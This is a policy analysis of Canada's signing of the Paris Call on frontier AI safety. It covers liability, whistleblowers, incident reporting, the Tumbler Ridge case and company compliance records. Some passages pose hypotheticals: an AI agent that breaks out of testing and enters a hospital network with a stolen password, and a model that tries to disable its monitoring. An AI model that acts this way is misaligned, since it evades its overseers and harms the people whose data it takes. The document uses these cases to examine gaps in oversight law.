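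The Nuclear Liability and Compensation Act is a precedent for a federal law on large-scale damage. It makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable for up to $1 billion in damage from an accident, even if the operator was not careless, and requires it to carry insurance or other security. This gives victims a defendant who can pay and gives the operator the "legal certainty" that the Paris Call mentions. A similar law for frontier models is conceivable, but AI is not firmly under federal authority as nuclear energy is, and provinces would probably challenge the law in court. Ottawa could at least raise the subject with them, which would go further than the declaration requires.

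### Whistleblowers

Canada is some distance from giving employees of AI companies either the confidential channels or the protection from retaliation that it promised in Paris.

The main federal whistleblower law, the Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act, covers the federal public sector. It would protect a CAISI official who reported wrongdoing in government, but not an engineer at Cohere. The Criminal Code makes it a crime for any employer, including a private company, to punish or threaten employees to stop them from telling law enforcement about an offence. But an engineer who saw managers ignore a test in which a model tried to disable its monitoring would usually have no offence to report, because ignoring such a test is legal. Employment law for AI companies is mostly provincial, and Ontario, where Cohere has its headquarters, has no general protection for private-sector whistleblowers.

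Bill C-34 would add a narrow reporting channel. Employees of a regulated service could write to the Commission about harmful content, the listed harmful behaviours or their employer's compliance, and ask it to keep their identity confidential. An official who exposed them would face a fine of up to $5,000 for a first offence. The bill does not ban reprisals by the employer, so confidentiality would not protect the job of an employee whose identity the company could guess, for example because only four people knew about the test result in question.

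MPs can find a model for fixing this in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the federal privacy statute for businesses. It lets an employee report a breach to the Privacy Commissioner in confidence and forbids the employer to dismiss, discipline or disadvantage her for it. Copying that ban into Bill C-34 would take a few lines, but the ban would protect only reports about chatbots, so Canada would need a wider law to keep the whole promise.

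### If an AI agent breaks into a hospital

A hypothetical case illustrates the gaps in incident reporting. Engineers at a foreign company are testing an AI agent in-house when it goes outside the test, enters an Ontario hospital's network with a stolen password and copies patients' files. The company finds the intrusion in its records the next day, but the hospital hasn't noticed it.

| | Present law | Bill C-34 | Paris Call |
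|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Must tell affected patients and, in serious cases, Ontario's privacy commissioner, once it knows | No new duty | Not a signatory |
| The developer | No clear duty to tell anyone in Canada | No duty, because the agent is not a public chatbot | If it signed, it "recognized the value" of sharing such information |
| Federal bodies | Can receive voluntary reports | The Commission can demand information only to enforce the bill | Same recognition of value between governments |

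The hospital has the clearest duty under present law. Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act requires it to tell patients at the first reasonable opportunity if their records are stolen, and to notify the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner. The hospital may also report the attack to the police and to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal agency that helps organisations respond to attacks. Bill C-8, the federal cybersecurity bill introduced in June 2025, covers incident reporting in telecommunications, energy, banking and transport, but not in hospitals.

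The hospital can't report a break-in that it hasn't discovered. The developer knows about the break-in but has no clear duty to tell anyone in Canada, so it could correct the fault, delete the files and say nothing. Federal privacy law requires a company to report failures of security around personal information under its own control, but here the hospital's security failed. Canada has no general duty to report a crime, and there may not have been one, because the offence of unauthorised computer use requires a person who acted fraudulently.

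Bill C-34 would make no difference to this case. It would matter slightly more if a member of the public had told a chatbot to shut down the hospital's systems and said that he wanted patients to die. The chatbot would then have to interrupt the conversation and refer him to a crisis service, although that response is poorly suited to a hacker. The Commission would also have to issue guidelines on when operators should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of a threat to someone's life, a painful question since the Tumbler Ridge shootings. Operators would not have to follow the guidelines. The minister must review the law within three years of that provision taking effect and recommend whether such reports should be compulsory. Even if they became compulsory, the reports would go to the police, not the hospital.

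If the developer had signed the Paris Call, the event would clearly be one of the "serious cyber and AI control incidents" in its third commitment. The developer would be under some moral pressure to report it but would not know whom to call, because the text names no recipient in any country. In Canada, CAISI, the Cyber Centre and the RCMP could each plausibly claim that role. The most realistic route may be for the developer to tell Britain's AI Security Institute, with which it already works. The British government would then warn the Canadian government through Five Eyes channels, and the Cyber Centre would telephone the hospital. That could work within hours, but only if the developer chose to make the first call.

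The federal government could shorten that route now, without legislation, by naming the Cyber Centre as the single contact for AI incidents and giving every company that signed in Paris a 24-hour phone number. Requiring the developer to use it, however, would take an act of Parliament.

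## Can a pledge without penalties protect Canadians?

AI companies have kept many of their voluntary safety promises, but their record is worse where a promise became expensive to keep or outsiders could not check whether it was kept. The Paris Call carries no penalties, and Canada has no law on frontier models that could add them, so this record is the best guide to how well the declaration will protect Canadians. Based on that record, the Paris Call may make companies somewhat more careful and open, but Canadians should not depend on it if a company finds one of its promises inconvenient.

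The debate in Canada started from an attack in February 2026 that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 November, the day after the signing, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* carried a blunt reply to anyone wondering how effective the industry's voluntary standards are: "Go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge." OpenAI, which signed in Paris, had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

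### Reactions to the signing

Scott wrote in BetaKit on 10 November that it was not yet clear how the commitments would be enforced. Scott also wrote that the companies had committed to "shutting down their systems when things go awry", but they promised only to have a means of doing so. A reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that OpenAI must now switch off a dangerous model. Such misunderstandings do some harm, because people who believe a danger is under control are less likely to ask for a law.

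The opposition parties appear to have said little about the signing. Two weeks later, on 23 November, David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations and a former justice minister, defended the government's general approach in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. He explained why Canada had given up on a comprehensive AI statute. Canada relies instead on building its own AI capacity, passing laws against particular problems and joining coalitions on particular issues.

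The Paris Call fits Lametti's approach as one of the coalitions, so binding protection would have to come from the targeted laws. Ottawa has passed some of these. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* lists the Protecting Victims Act, on sexualised deepfakes made without consent, and the Strong and Free Elections Act, on election misinformation made with AI. Both respond to harms that voters and politicians had already seen. Parliament has passed no such law for frontier models, the one area that the Paris Call covers, so under Lametti's approach Canadians currently have only the coalition in that area.

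### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026).

OpenAI had detected the attacker's account eight months earlier, in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote to AI minister Evan Solomon that an automated system had detected the account. Employees then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for contacting law enforcement. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the user's conversations described gun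 violence.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. The company told reporters that it had considered alerting Canadian authorities in 2025 but decided against it. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that OpenAI found the second account only after police named the attacker, and then gave it to investigators.

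Solomon and three other ministers met the company on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary's letter set out what OpenAI would do:

- work with the Canadian government and experts on its criteria for going to the police, and be more open about its reports to them;
- set up a direct contact with Canadian police, which the ministers had asked for;
- direct users in distress to help in their own area;
- get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts.

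O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company would act. Under the new criteria, it would report the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. She wrote that the work with outside experts on the criteria took place "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI had a rule under which it would have reported this account, but it had not applied that rule to people it had already banned. O'Leary did not say in the letter when the criteria changed, or promise a review of old cases.

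In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a letter to the town's newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. Chiang counts seven lawsuits filed by victims' families before September. On 2 September teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed about thirty more in California. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). This contradicts O'Leary's account, which says the reviewers had not identified imminent planning.

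British Columbia sued OpenAI in California later that month. Attorney General Niki Sharma said the company would not give the conversations to the provincial government, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) adds that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised. This is one side's allegation, reported by an outlet with less standing than the Canadian press, but it is serious because OpenAI made those promises to a government.

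The federal government's main legislative response is in Bill C-34, which it introduced four months after the attack and after years of work on online safety legislation. The bill has not passed, and it would lead only to non-binding guidelines on when a chatbot company should call the police. Almost ten months after the shootings, OpenAI still gets to decide whether to call the police, the same decision its reviewers made in June 2025.

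### Is Tumbler Ridge a fair comparison?

The Paris Call covers what frontier models can do and how they might fail, but the case concerned what one person typed into a chatbot. Even if every signatory had been following every clause in June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers would have faced the same decision under the same internal rule. Evaluators might have tested whether ChatGPT gave useful help to someone planning violence, and OpenAI might have disclosed the result, but neither would have led anyone to call the police in British Columbia.

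The phrase "precursor signals of serious harm", in the text on Government.nl, comes closer, since on its own it could include a user who describes gun violence. The surrounding sentences are about cyberattacks, loss of control and risks that spread from one system to another, so the drafters probably had system failures in mind rather than dangerous users. Even if the phrase does cover such users, OpenAI could have kept silent without breaking the pledge, because the signatories only recognised the value of sharing such signals.

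The comparison is much stronger as evidence about who makes the decisions. OpenAI set the threshold, its employees applied it, and the public learned of their decision only after the attack. The Paris Call leaves similar judgments, such as when to admit outside testers and what to report, to developers' own employees. Even careful and well-meaning employees, as OpenAI's reviewers may have been, can get an important decision wrong with nobody in a position to correct them.

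However, the critics conflate a bad rule with a broken promise. By its own account, OpenAI followed its policy in June 2025. The policy was too lenient, which the company more or less conceded when it changed the criteria. Penalties for breaking a pledge would not have helped, since OpenAI had not broken one. Only an outside body with the power to set the threshold, or at least to inspect it, could have made a difference. It is impossible to know whether the police would then have prevented the attack.

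The letter of 26 February is a better test of whether pledges work. In it, OpenAI, which later signed in Paris, made specific promises to the Canadian government about a danger to Canadians, with no penalties for breaking them. Some of these promises are easy to check. The RCMP knows whether it has a direct contact at OpenAI, and the company could publish the number of cases it refers to Canadian police each year. Others are nearly impossible to check from outside, because nobody can judge whether OpenAI's criteria have improved without seeing the cases it applied them to. British Columbia could not get one user's conversations even though the user was dead and the company had apologised.

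Binding rules are also easier to justify for reporting incidents with frontier models than for reporting users' conversations. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If the law forced OpenAI to report every alarming conversation, the police would receive the names of people who were writing crime fiction or venting their anger, and some people who needed help would stop asking for it. O'Leary's letter rightly cites privacy as a reason for caution. But a laboratory that tells a government how its agent broke out of a test usually doesn't expose anyone's private conversations. It may expose trade secrets, but officials already handle those in many industries.

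Legislating after a frontier AI incident that hurt nobody, though, is politically much harder than legislating after a school shooting. If Parliament doesn't act until a frontier AI incident hurts someone, the Paris Call will be the main protection until then.

### CeSIA and the missing limits

Stanciuc also reported the view of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an independent French think tank on major AI risks, that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. In the same report, Stanciuc pointed to the lack of shared risk thresholds.

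CeSIA had been campaigning for limits of this kind since at least September 2025, when its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its supporters, who included more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI leaders, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025), Segerie argues that countries that cannot agree on what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do". The Paris Call came seven weeks before the deadline and contains no such agreement.

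An earlier declaration had also disappointed the group. In February 2026, official delegations from more than 80 countries met in New Delhi for the fourth international AI summit and produced a declaration organised into seven "chakras", or pillars. CeSIA titled its newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

Governments already knew of the idea when Carney signed the Paris Call. Two and a half years earlier, at the Seoul summit of May 2024, Canada and more than twenty other countries had agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. CFG, a European think tank, proposed that countries take the first joint steps towards international thresholds at the Paris summit of February 2025. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of that summit's statement,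 found that the draft failed to build on any commitments from earlier summits.

Such limits are harder to set for AI than for aviation. Regulators accept a fault that could destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this because they know how often pumps, valves and computers fail. Nobody has similar figures for how often a frontier model will escape its developer's control, so any government that set a maximum probability would be guessing.

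A limit can instead refer to something evaluators can measure. For example, governments could agree that no developer may release a model that completes a certain simulated attack on a power company until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards hold. Developers might train a model to score just below the limit, and a limit set in 2026 could be outdated a year later. But governments could revise it openly, while a company can change its private limit without giving anyone else a say.

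Supporters of the Paris Call can reasonably reply that the common framework has to come first, since countries cannot agree on a limit before they agree on how to measure what it limits. I find that persuasive about the order of work, but the framework has no deadline. The signatories can therefore delay thresholds for as long as they delay the framework, so CeSIA's objection still applies.

### From voluntary promises to law

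A pledge can protect people indirectly if it gives legislators something to turn into law. This happened with the safety policies that companies promised in Seoul. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 required the largest developers to publish such policies and follow them, or face fines. Legislators did not have to invent the document, because most of the companies had already written one. Companies that already claimed to meet the requirement would also have found it hard to argue that it was impossible.

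The drawback was that the law let each company define its own thresholds, as the voluntary version had. When a legislature copies a pledge, it tends to copy the terms the industry was willing to accept, so a weak clause in the Paris Call could end up in a statute.

Canada has already tried a voluntary AI code, without success. In September 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched a code of conduct for generative AI. He told a conference in Montréal that it would "build safety and trust as the technology spreads", and about a dozen companies and organisations, including BlackBerry, Telus and Cohere, signed at the start, according to infonews.ca's *Ottawa rolls out voluntary code of conduct for AI*. The government presented the code as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

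That bill lapsed in January 2025. Two months later, Champagne announced six more signatories to the code, a guide for managers of AI systems and a new advisory group on safe and secure AI (Government of Canada, *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence*, 2025). The announcement was reasonable, since a voluntary code is better than nothing when a law has failed. But more than three years after the code's launch, no general AI law has replaced this stopgap. An official who wanted to avoid legislating on frontier models could use the Paris Call in the same way.

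Federal officials have defended the code. In testimony to the House of Commons ethics committee, published on openparliament.ca, Mark Schaan called it "extraordinarily helpful" as a way for companies to commit to good practice when they develop and deploy AI. He also argued that international standards would help firms show customers that their systems are unlikely to harm them. Both points have some force for a bank choosing a supplier, but they offer less to someone who is harmed by a model without being a customer.

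Before the Paris Call existed, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University sent a memo to the federal task force on AI strategy. It described Canada's 2025 G7 presidency as an opportunity to turn international commitments into "concrete domestic policies". By that reasoning, signing the Paris Call would be useful to the extent that Ottawa follows it with its own rules.

The government has two modest tools for doing so without a new statute. It is developing a Trusted AI Certification programme, which is supposed to help people and businesses identify responsible AI systems, and it is renewing funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme. Certification is also voluntary, but unlike a pledge, it requires someone other than the company to decide whether the company meets the criteria, and the certificate can be withdrawn. If Ottawa based the criteria for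 frontier models on the disclosure and evaluation clauses of the Paris Call, OpenAI or Cohere would risk publicly losing certification by ignoring them. For now, the programme aims to help buyers choose, and a developer that did not care about the label could decline to take part.

### LawZero's signature

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation, signed the declaration although he has called for much stronger measures than it contains. The Prime Minister of Canada's list names him beside LawZero but gives no reason for the decision. Scott notes that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Canadian AI pioneer, had been calling for measures like those in the declaration. He links to an earlier BetaKit report that both had joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international AI regulator. The Canadian Press reported that Bengio also addressed a UN council on AI on 23 September.

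The most likely reason he signed is that he saw the pledge as a first step towards something stronger. Signing also gives LawZero, as a research organisation, a good claim to help write the common framework, because the first commitment is addressed to "policy makers, researchers and developers". Most of the framework's requirements are still undecided, and the companies will send plenty of people to help decide them. If researchers refused to sign because the text was weak, those requirements might end up weak too.

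Because Bengio is respected, readers may take his support for a declaration that asks so little as a sign that its promises are adequate, which he may not believe. LawZero is also due to receive federal money, $150 million by Solomon's figure, so it should not count as an independent judge of whether Ottawa made a good decision. These problems don't make its signature a mistake. If the framework never appears, LawZero can complain as a party to the agreement, and journalists would probably listen.

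The same list includes SaferAI, a French organisation that scores companies on how they manage risk. Its signature may be more useful than it looks, because the Paris Call has no procedure for checking on signatories and SaferAI was already assessing companies.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Five of the ten companies on Ottawa's list had made similar international or American promises before, so they have a record. The American promises date from 2023, when the White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies. The Seoul commitments of 2024 included a promise to publish a safety policy by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

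| Paris signatory | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | On METR's list of published policies, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia | No | No | No |

The most thorough check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

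The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. Wang and colleagues could count only public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The average of 52 per cent therefore probably understates what the companies were doing. But the public could not tell whether a company that published nothing was keeping its promise. The study recommends that companies publish how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify, which the Paris Call does not require any signatory to do.

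OpenAI's first place also deserves some caution. The study appeared in August 2025, two months after OpenAI's reviewers decided not to call the Canadian police. The eight commitments did not include reporting dangerous users, so a company could do well on all of them and still make a grave misjudgment about when to call the police.

The Seoul commitments are a better test because companies agreed to publish policies by a set date. METR's March 2025 review lists twelve companies with published policies. Ten were among the sixteen original Seoul signatories, and the other six, including Mistral, were not on the list. The promise had a real effect, since few of these companies had a public policy before 2024, but those that missed the deadline faced no consequences. Mistral still signed the next declaration, and the hosts had no rule that would have let them ask about its Seoul commitment.

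A company can publish a safety policy that is still weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to do so. The policies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice from every existing policy would have scored only 52 per cent.

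That last figure suggests that the standard was strict, perhaps stricter than is fair for an industry this young, and SaferAI also campaigns for stronger rules. Even so, one of the weaknesses it found is hard to excuse. Almost none of the companies specified the level of ability at which they would pause development, although that was the centre of their promise in Seoul. They produced the kind of document they had promised but left out the part most likely to cost them money. Developers could respond to the Paris Call in the same way, by disclosing a model's abilities at length without ever saying what they would do about a dangerous one.

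A company can also avoid a commitment by choosing how to define its terms. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanied its major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This was defensible, as OpenAI had more capable models at the time. But OpenAI made that judgment itself, and it could do so again under the Paris Call, which does not define "frontier model".

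Anthropic's pledge worked at first but later gave way. In its safety policy, the company had promised stricter safeguards for any model that might help people with little expertise make weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that risk. No law required it to, and the safeguards cost money and annoyed some legitimate users. This is probably the best evidence that a promise without penalties can change what a frontier developer does.

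Early in 2026, however, Anthropic gave up a more important promise, never to train or deploy a model before showing that its safeguards were sufficient. CeSIA's newsletter *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* calls this the company's flagship commitment and says that Anthropic had just broken with it. A safeguard that a company can remove just before it becomes burdensome protects people only while it is easy to keep. Defenders could answer that Anthropic changed its policy openly and that a company is entitled to revise its own rules, but that makes little difference to people who had relied on the promise.

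CeSIA adds that most observers missed the change because they were following Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. This weakens the argument that publicity is enough to hold companies to their promises, since a company that removes a promise from its website faces embarrassment only if somebody notices. SaferAI and CeSIA are small organisations, but a government that signed the same declaration could assign one official to keep a copy of each company's promises and report the changes.

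No public assessment appears to score Telus, BlackBerry, Cohere or the other signatories of Canada's own voluntary code on the promises they made from 2023 onwards. They may have kept every promise. A few researchers could do a study like the one on the White House commitments in some months, using the companies' published documents. The federal government asked Canadians to trust a second voluntary pledge before it had told them the results of the first.

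## Can the pledge work without the United States, China and Google?

American and Chinese companies train most of the world's frontier models, but neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. An American company can still sign for itself, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The declaration therefore covers some of the most important developers, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

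Canada and its partners could try to make up for the absence of the United States, China and Google by using their markets, government purchasing and electricity as bargaining power. Canada has little of this power on its own, while the European Union has much more because it also has an AI law.

### Which developers are missing

| Developer | Home country | Paris Call | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
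| OpenAI, Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | France | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | No |
| Google, Meta, xAI (part of SpaceX) | United States | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | China | No | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and only Google did not sign in Paris. Its absence leaves a large gap because it puts its models into its search engine, email and phones, and it made no promise in Paris to share a warning if one of them fails. Google also competes with the companies that signed, so if OpenAI delayed a release by a month to let outsiders test the model, some of its customers might move to Google.

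China's absence causes a different problem, because Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which a Canadian firm can download and run without any contact with the developer. CAISI, the federal AI safety institute, can test these models as freely as it can test Cohere's Command A+, which partly makes up for the lack of a disclosure promise. But CAISI can't find out what happened during training unless the developer reports it.

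Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), a French account of the signing, lists Google, Meta and xAI among the absentees but gives no reasons. It notes that all three companies had accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024, so they can't object to voluntary promises in general. A Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, also signed in Seoul.

Google may have preferred an arrangement led by its own government. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* cites a CNBC report that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for a US-led coalition on AI risks at the G7 summit in June 2026. But Anthropic signed in Paris anyway, so this preference can't be the whole explanation. Meta refused to sign a European code of practice in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and of demands that went beyond the law. The Paris Call's undefined terms might have worried Meta too,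 though that is a guess.

It is even less clear why China did not sign, or whether Macron invited it to. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai, so it doesn't reject international cooperation on AI in general.

### The American alternative

EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reported in October that the White House opposed global governance of AI, as Trump had told the UN a month earlier. *Canada forges deals with Europe in search for new AI allies* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2025) described a US policy of pushing other countries towards American models and hardware, and of tying cooperation on AI to investment in the United States.

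The US government accepts some checks on developers, provided that it arranges them itself. On 29 September 2026, six weeks before the Paris meeting, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't limited to future systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (Euronews, 2026) used the phrase "morally binding", which would also fit the Paris Call.

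The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published some, after its AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, had met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
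- **By 31 January 2027**, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord is easier to check than the Paris Call, which has no comparable deadlines. On 1 January, for example, a journalist can ask Google who its auditor is. However, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies also set their own minimum standards, so a company could choose an easy one and meet it.

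Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the framework legal force. Canadians might benefit from that more than from anything in the Paris text, since they use the same American models. But Canada would have no say in the rules, and the US government could write them with only American users in mind. That is a realistic concern, because in June the US government temporarily cut foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models.

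### Can OpenAI and Anthropic keep both promises?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both texts. Their demands are mostly compatible and partly complementary. An auditor typically checks whether a company follows its own procedures, such as getting the safety team's approval before a release, while an evaluator tests the model itself. A company with lax procedures could pass an audit even if its model were dangerous, and testing one model would not reveal that managers routinely ignored their safety team.

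One firm could do both jobs if it had the staff, which would make complying with both texts less work for OpenAI than the length of the two lists suggests. But an auditor's report can stay inside the company, whereas the Paris signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings. The White House statement sets no deadline for publication.

Conflict is most likely over sharing information with foreign governments. Suppose Anthropic discovers that one of its agents has entered a Canadian company's network, and American officials ask it to keep the details secret while they investigate. The Paris Call encourages Anthropic to warn Canada. But Anthropic only recognised the value of sharing such information, so the two texts are compatible here, and it could do as the American officials ask without breaking a firm promise.

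If Washington turned the accord into law, the Paris Call would gain some force through its clause on complying with national safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have promised France and Canada, as well as their own government, to obey the American standard, while Google would have promised only Washington.

### The case for a middle-power coalition

Middle powers are states such as Canada, France and Norway that have influence but neither the size nor the AI industry of the United States or China. In a speech in Davos in January 2026, Carney called on them to work together against greater powers. That June, AI policy writers, advisers and advocates met at the British High Commission in Ottawa. BetaKit reports that they suggested middle powers could work together to create a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China and perhaps led by Canada.

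Such an authority would need to influence companies that its members do not host. The argument that it could do so rests on five premises, some much better supported than others.

**The members can test frontier models well.** This is the most secure premise, at least if Britain takes part, because its AI Security Institute already does this work. Several institutes could divide the tests, with one specialising in cyberattacks and another in biological weapons. CAISI's $100 million in federal funding, spread over several years, could pay for a respectable share of the testing. But the institutes' skill would not enable them to make a company give them access to its models.

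**Companies want access to the members' markets.** The six undisputed signatories have about 140 million people, compared with about 340 million in the United States. Almost half live in France, which, like Finland and the Netherlands, follows EU rules for general-purpose models. Canada, with about 41 million people, can set its own rules, but large technology companies can do without the Canadian market for a while. In 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under the Online News Act. Google threatened to do the same, then agreed to pay $100 million a year. Google also left Canada out when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, and Canadians did not get access until February 2024.

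These cases suggest that a company compares the cost of a rule with what Canada is worth to it. Outside testing of a model costs far less than $100 million a year, so most developers would probably accept a Canadian testing rule if that were the only cost. They would be less likely to accept a rule that forced them to delay every release worldwide.

The US government may also retaliate on a company's behalf. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies, and Ottawa dropped the tax two days later, hours before the first payment was due. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank on economic sovereignty, told Osman and Hemmadi that fear of such retaliation had made Canada hesitant to confront the technology giants. A coalition would help if Washington were reluctant to punish every member at once, but Washington could still single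 out Canada, which depends far more on US trade than France does.

**Public buyers can set conditions.** A government can refuse to buy a model that no outsider has tested, and governments acting together could apply that condition to large sums. Canada is the only country outside Europe in SAFE, a €150 billion European programme for defence procurement. European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen wants member states to spend 10 per cent of their defence investment on critical technologies such as AI, quantum computing and space. Ten per cent of SAFE would be €15 billion, though only part of that would go to AI. SAFE favours suppliers from Europe and its partners, so conditions on this money would influence Cohere and Mistral more than Google.

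**Developers need the members' computing sites.** Canada and Norway have cold climates and plenty of hydroelectric power, which suit data centres. A government could make a permit or a power connection conditional on safety commitments. Its bargaining position would be best before construction, but at that stage the company could still choose to build elsewhere, such as in Texas.

Canada's own spending gives it little influence here. By December 2025 Ottawa had committed $705 million to a supercomputing system, nearly $342 million to processing power for researchers and $240 million to Cohere's data centre project, Osman and Hemmadi report. The total is about $1.3 billion, or a little over US$900 million. The US Department of Energy was sponsoring two supercomputers worth slightly more than that. CeSIA puts the American technology giants' expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at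 US$650 billion, roughly 700 times the Canadian total.

Pooling computing power with other countries is still at the planning stage. In February 2026 Solomon and his Norwegian counterpart, Karianne Tung, agreed to explore wider access to computing power and cooperation on frontier models with safety built in from the start. They also agreed to explore whether Norway might join the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which aims to reduce members' dependence on foreign technology, according to the Government of Norway's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*. The statement includes no sums or dates.

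**One standard everywhere is cheaper than several.** This argument is quite persuasive for testing before release, because a developer usually sells the same model in every country. Once it has paid for a proper test to meet one large market's requirements, it can give the results to other countries at almost no cost. The argument is weaker for duties that a company can perform country by country. For example, it could report incidents to France but not to Canada.

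### "Nothing would happen"

An AI policy adviser at the Ottawa meeting doubted Canada's influence, saying that "nothing would happen" if Carney announced that he wanted to pause the development of AI capabilities. BetaKit attended on condition that it did not name the speakers, so readers cannot tell how experienced the adviser is. The adviser is almost certainly right about a pause, because Cohere is Canada's only sizeable developer and stopping it would not slow OpenAI or DeepSeek.

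The adviser thought Canada lacked "the right chips" to demand a pause and needed a coalition to get them, but did not conclude that Canada should give up. A coalition would help if its members' combined markets and purchases were large enough, or if one of them already had a strong law, but countries without bargaining chips do not gain any just by meeting. A pause is also the most demanding thing anyone could ask of a developer, so failing to obtain one would be weak evidence that Canada could not obtain test results.

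Another participant, an advocate just back from California, said that people working on frontier models at several large companies did not regard the American government as reliable and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate". This is one person's account of private conversations, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, Canada may find allies inside companies whose executives did not sign, and the confidential channels promised to whistleblowers would be more useful than they appear.

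Carney's commitment to the idea is uncertain. According to the same BetaKit report, he agreed at the G7 summit that the United States could lead an AI coalition. He may simply have been realistic about who has the power, and his position fits Solomon's earlier statement that "Canada can't regulate alone". But it is awkward for someone who might lead a group intended to stand apart from Washington.

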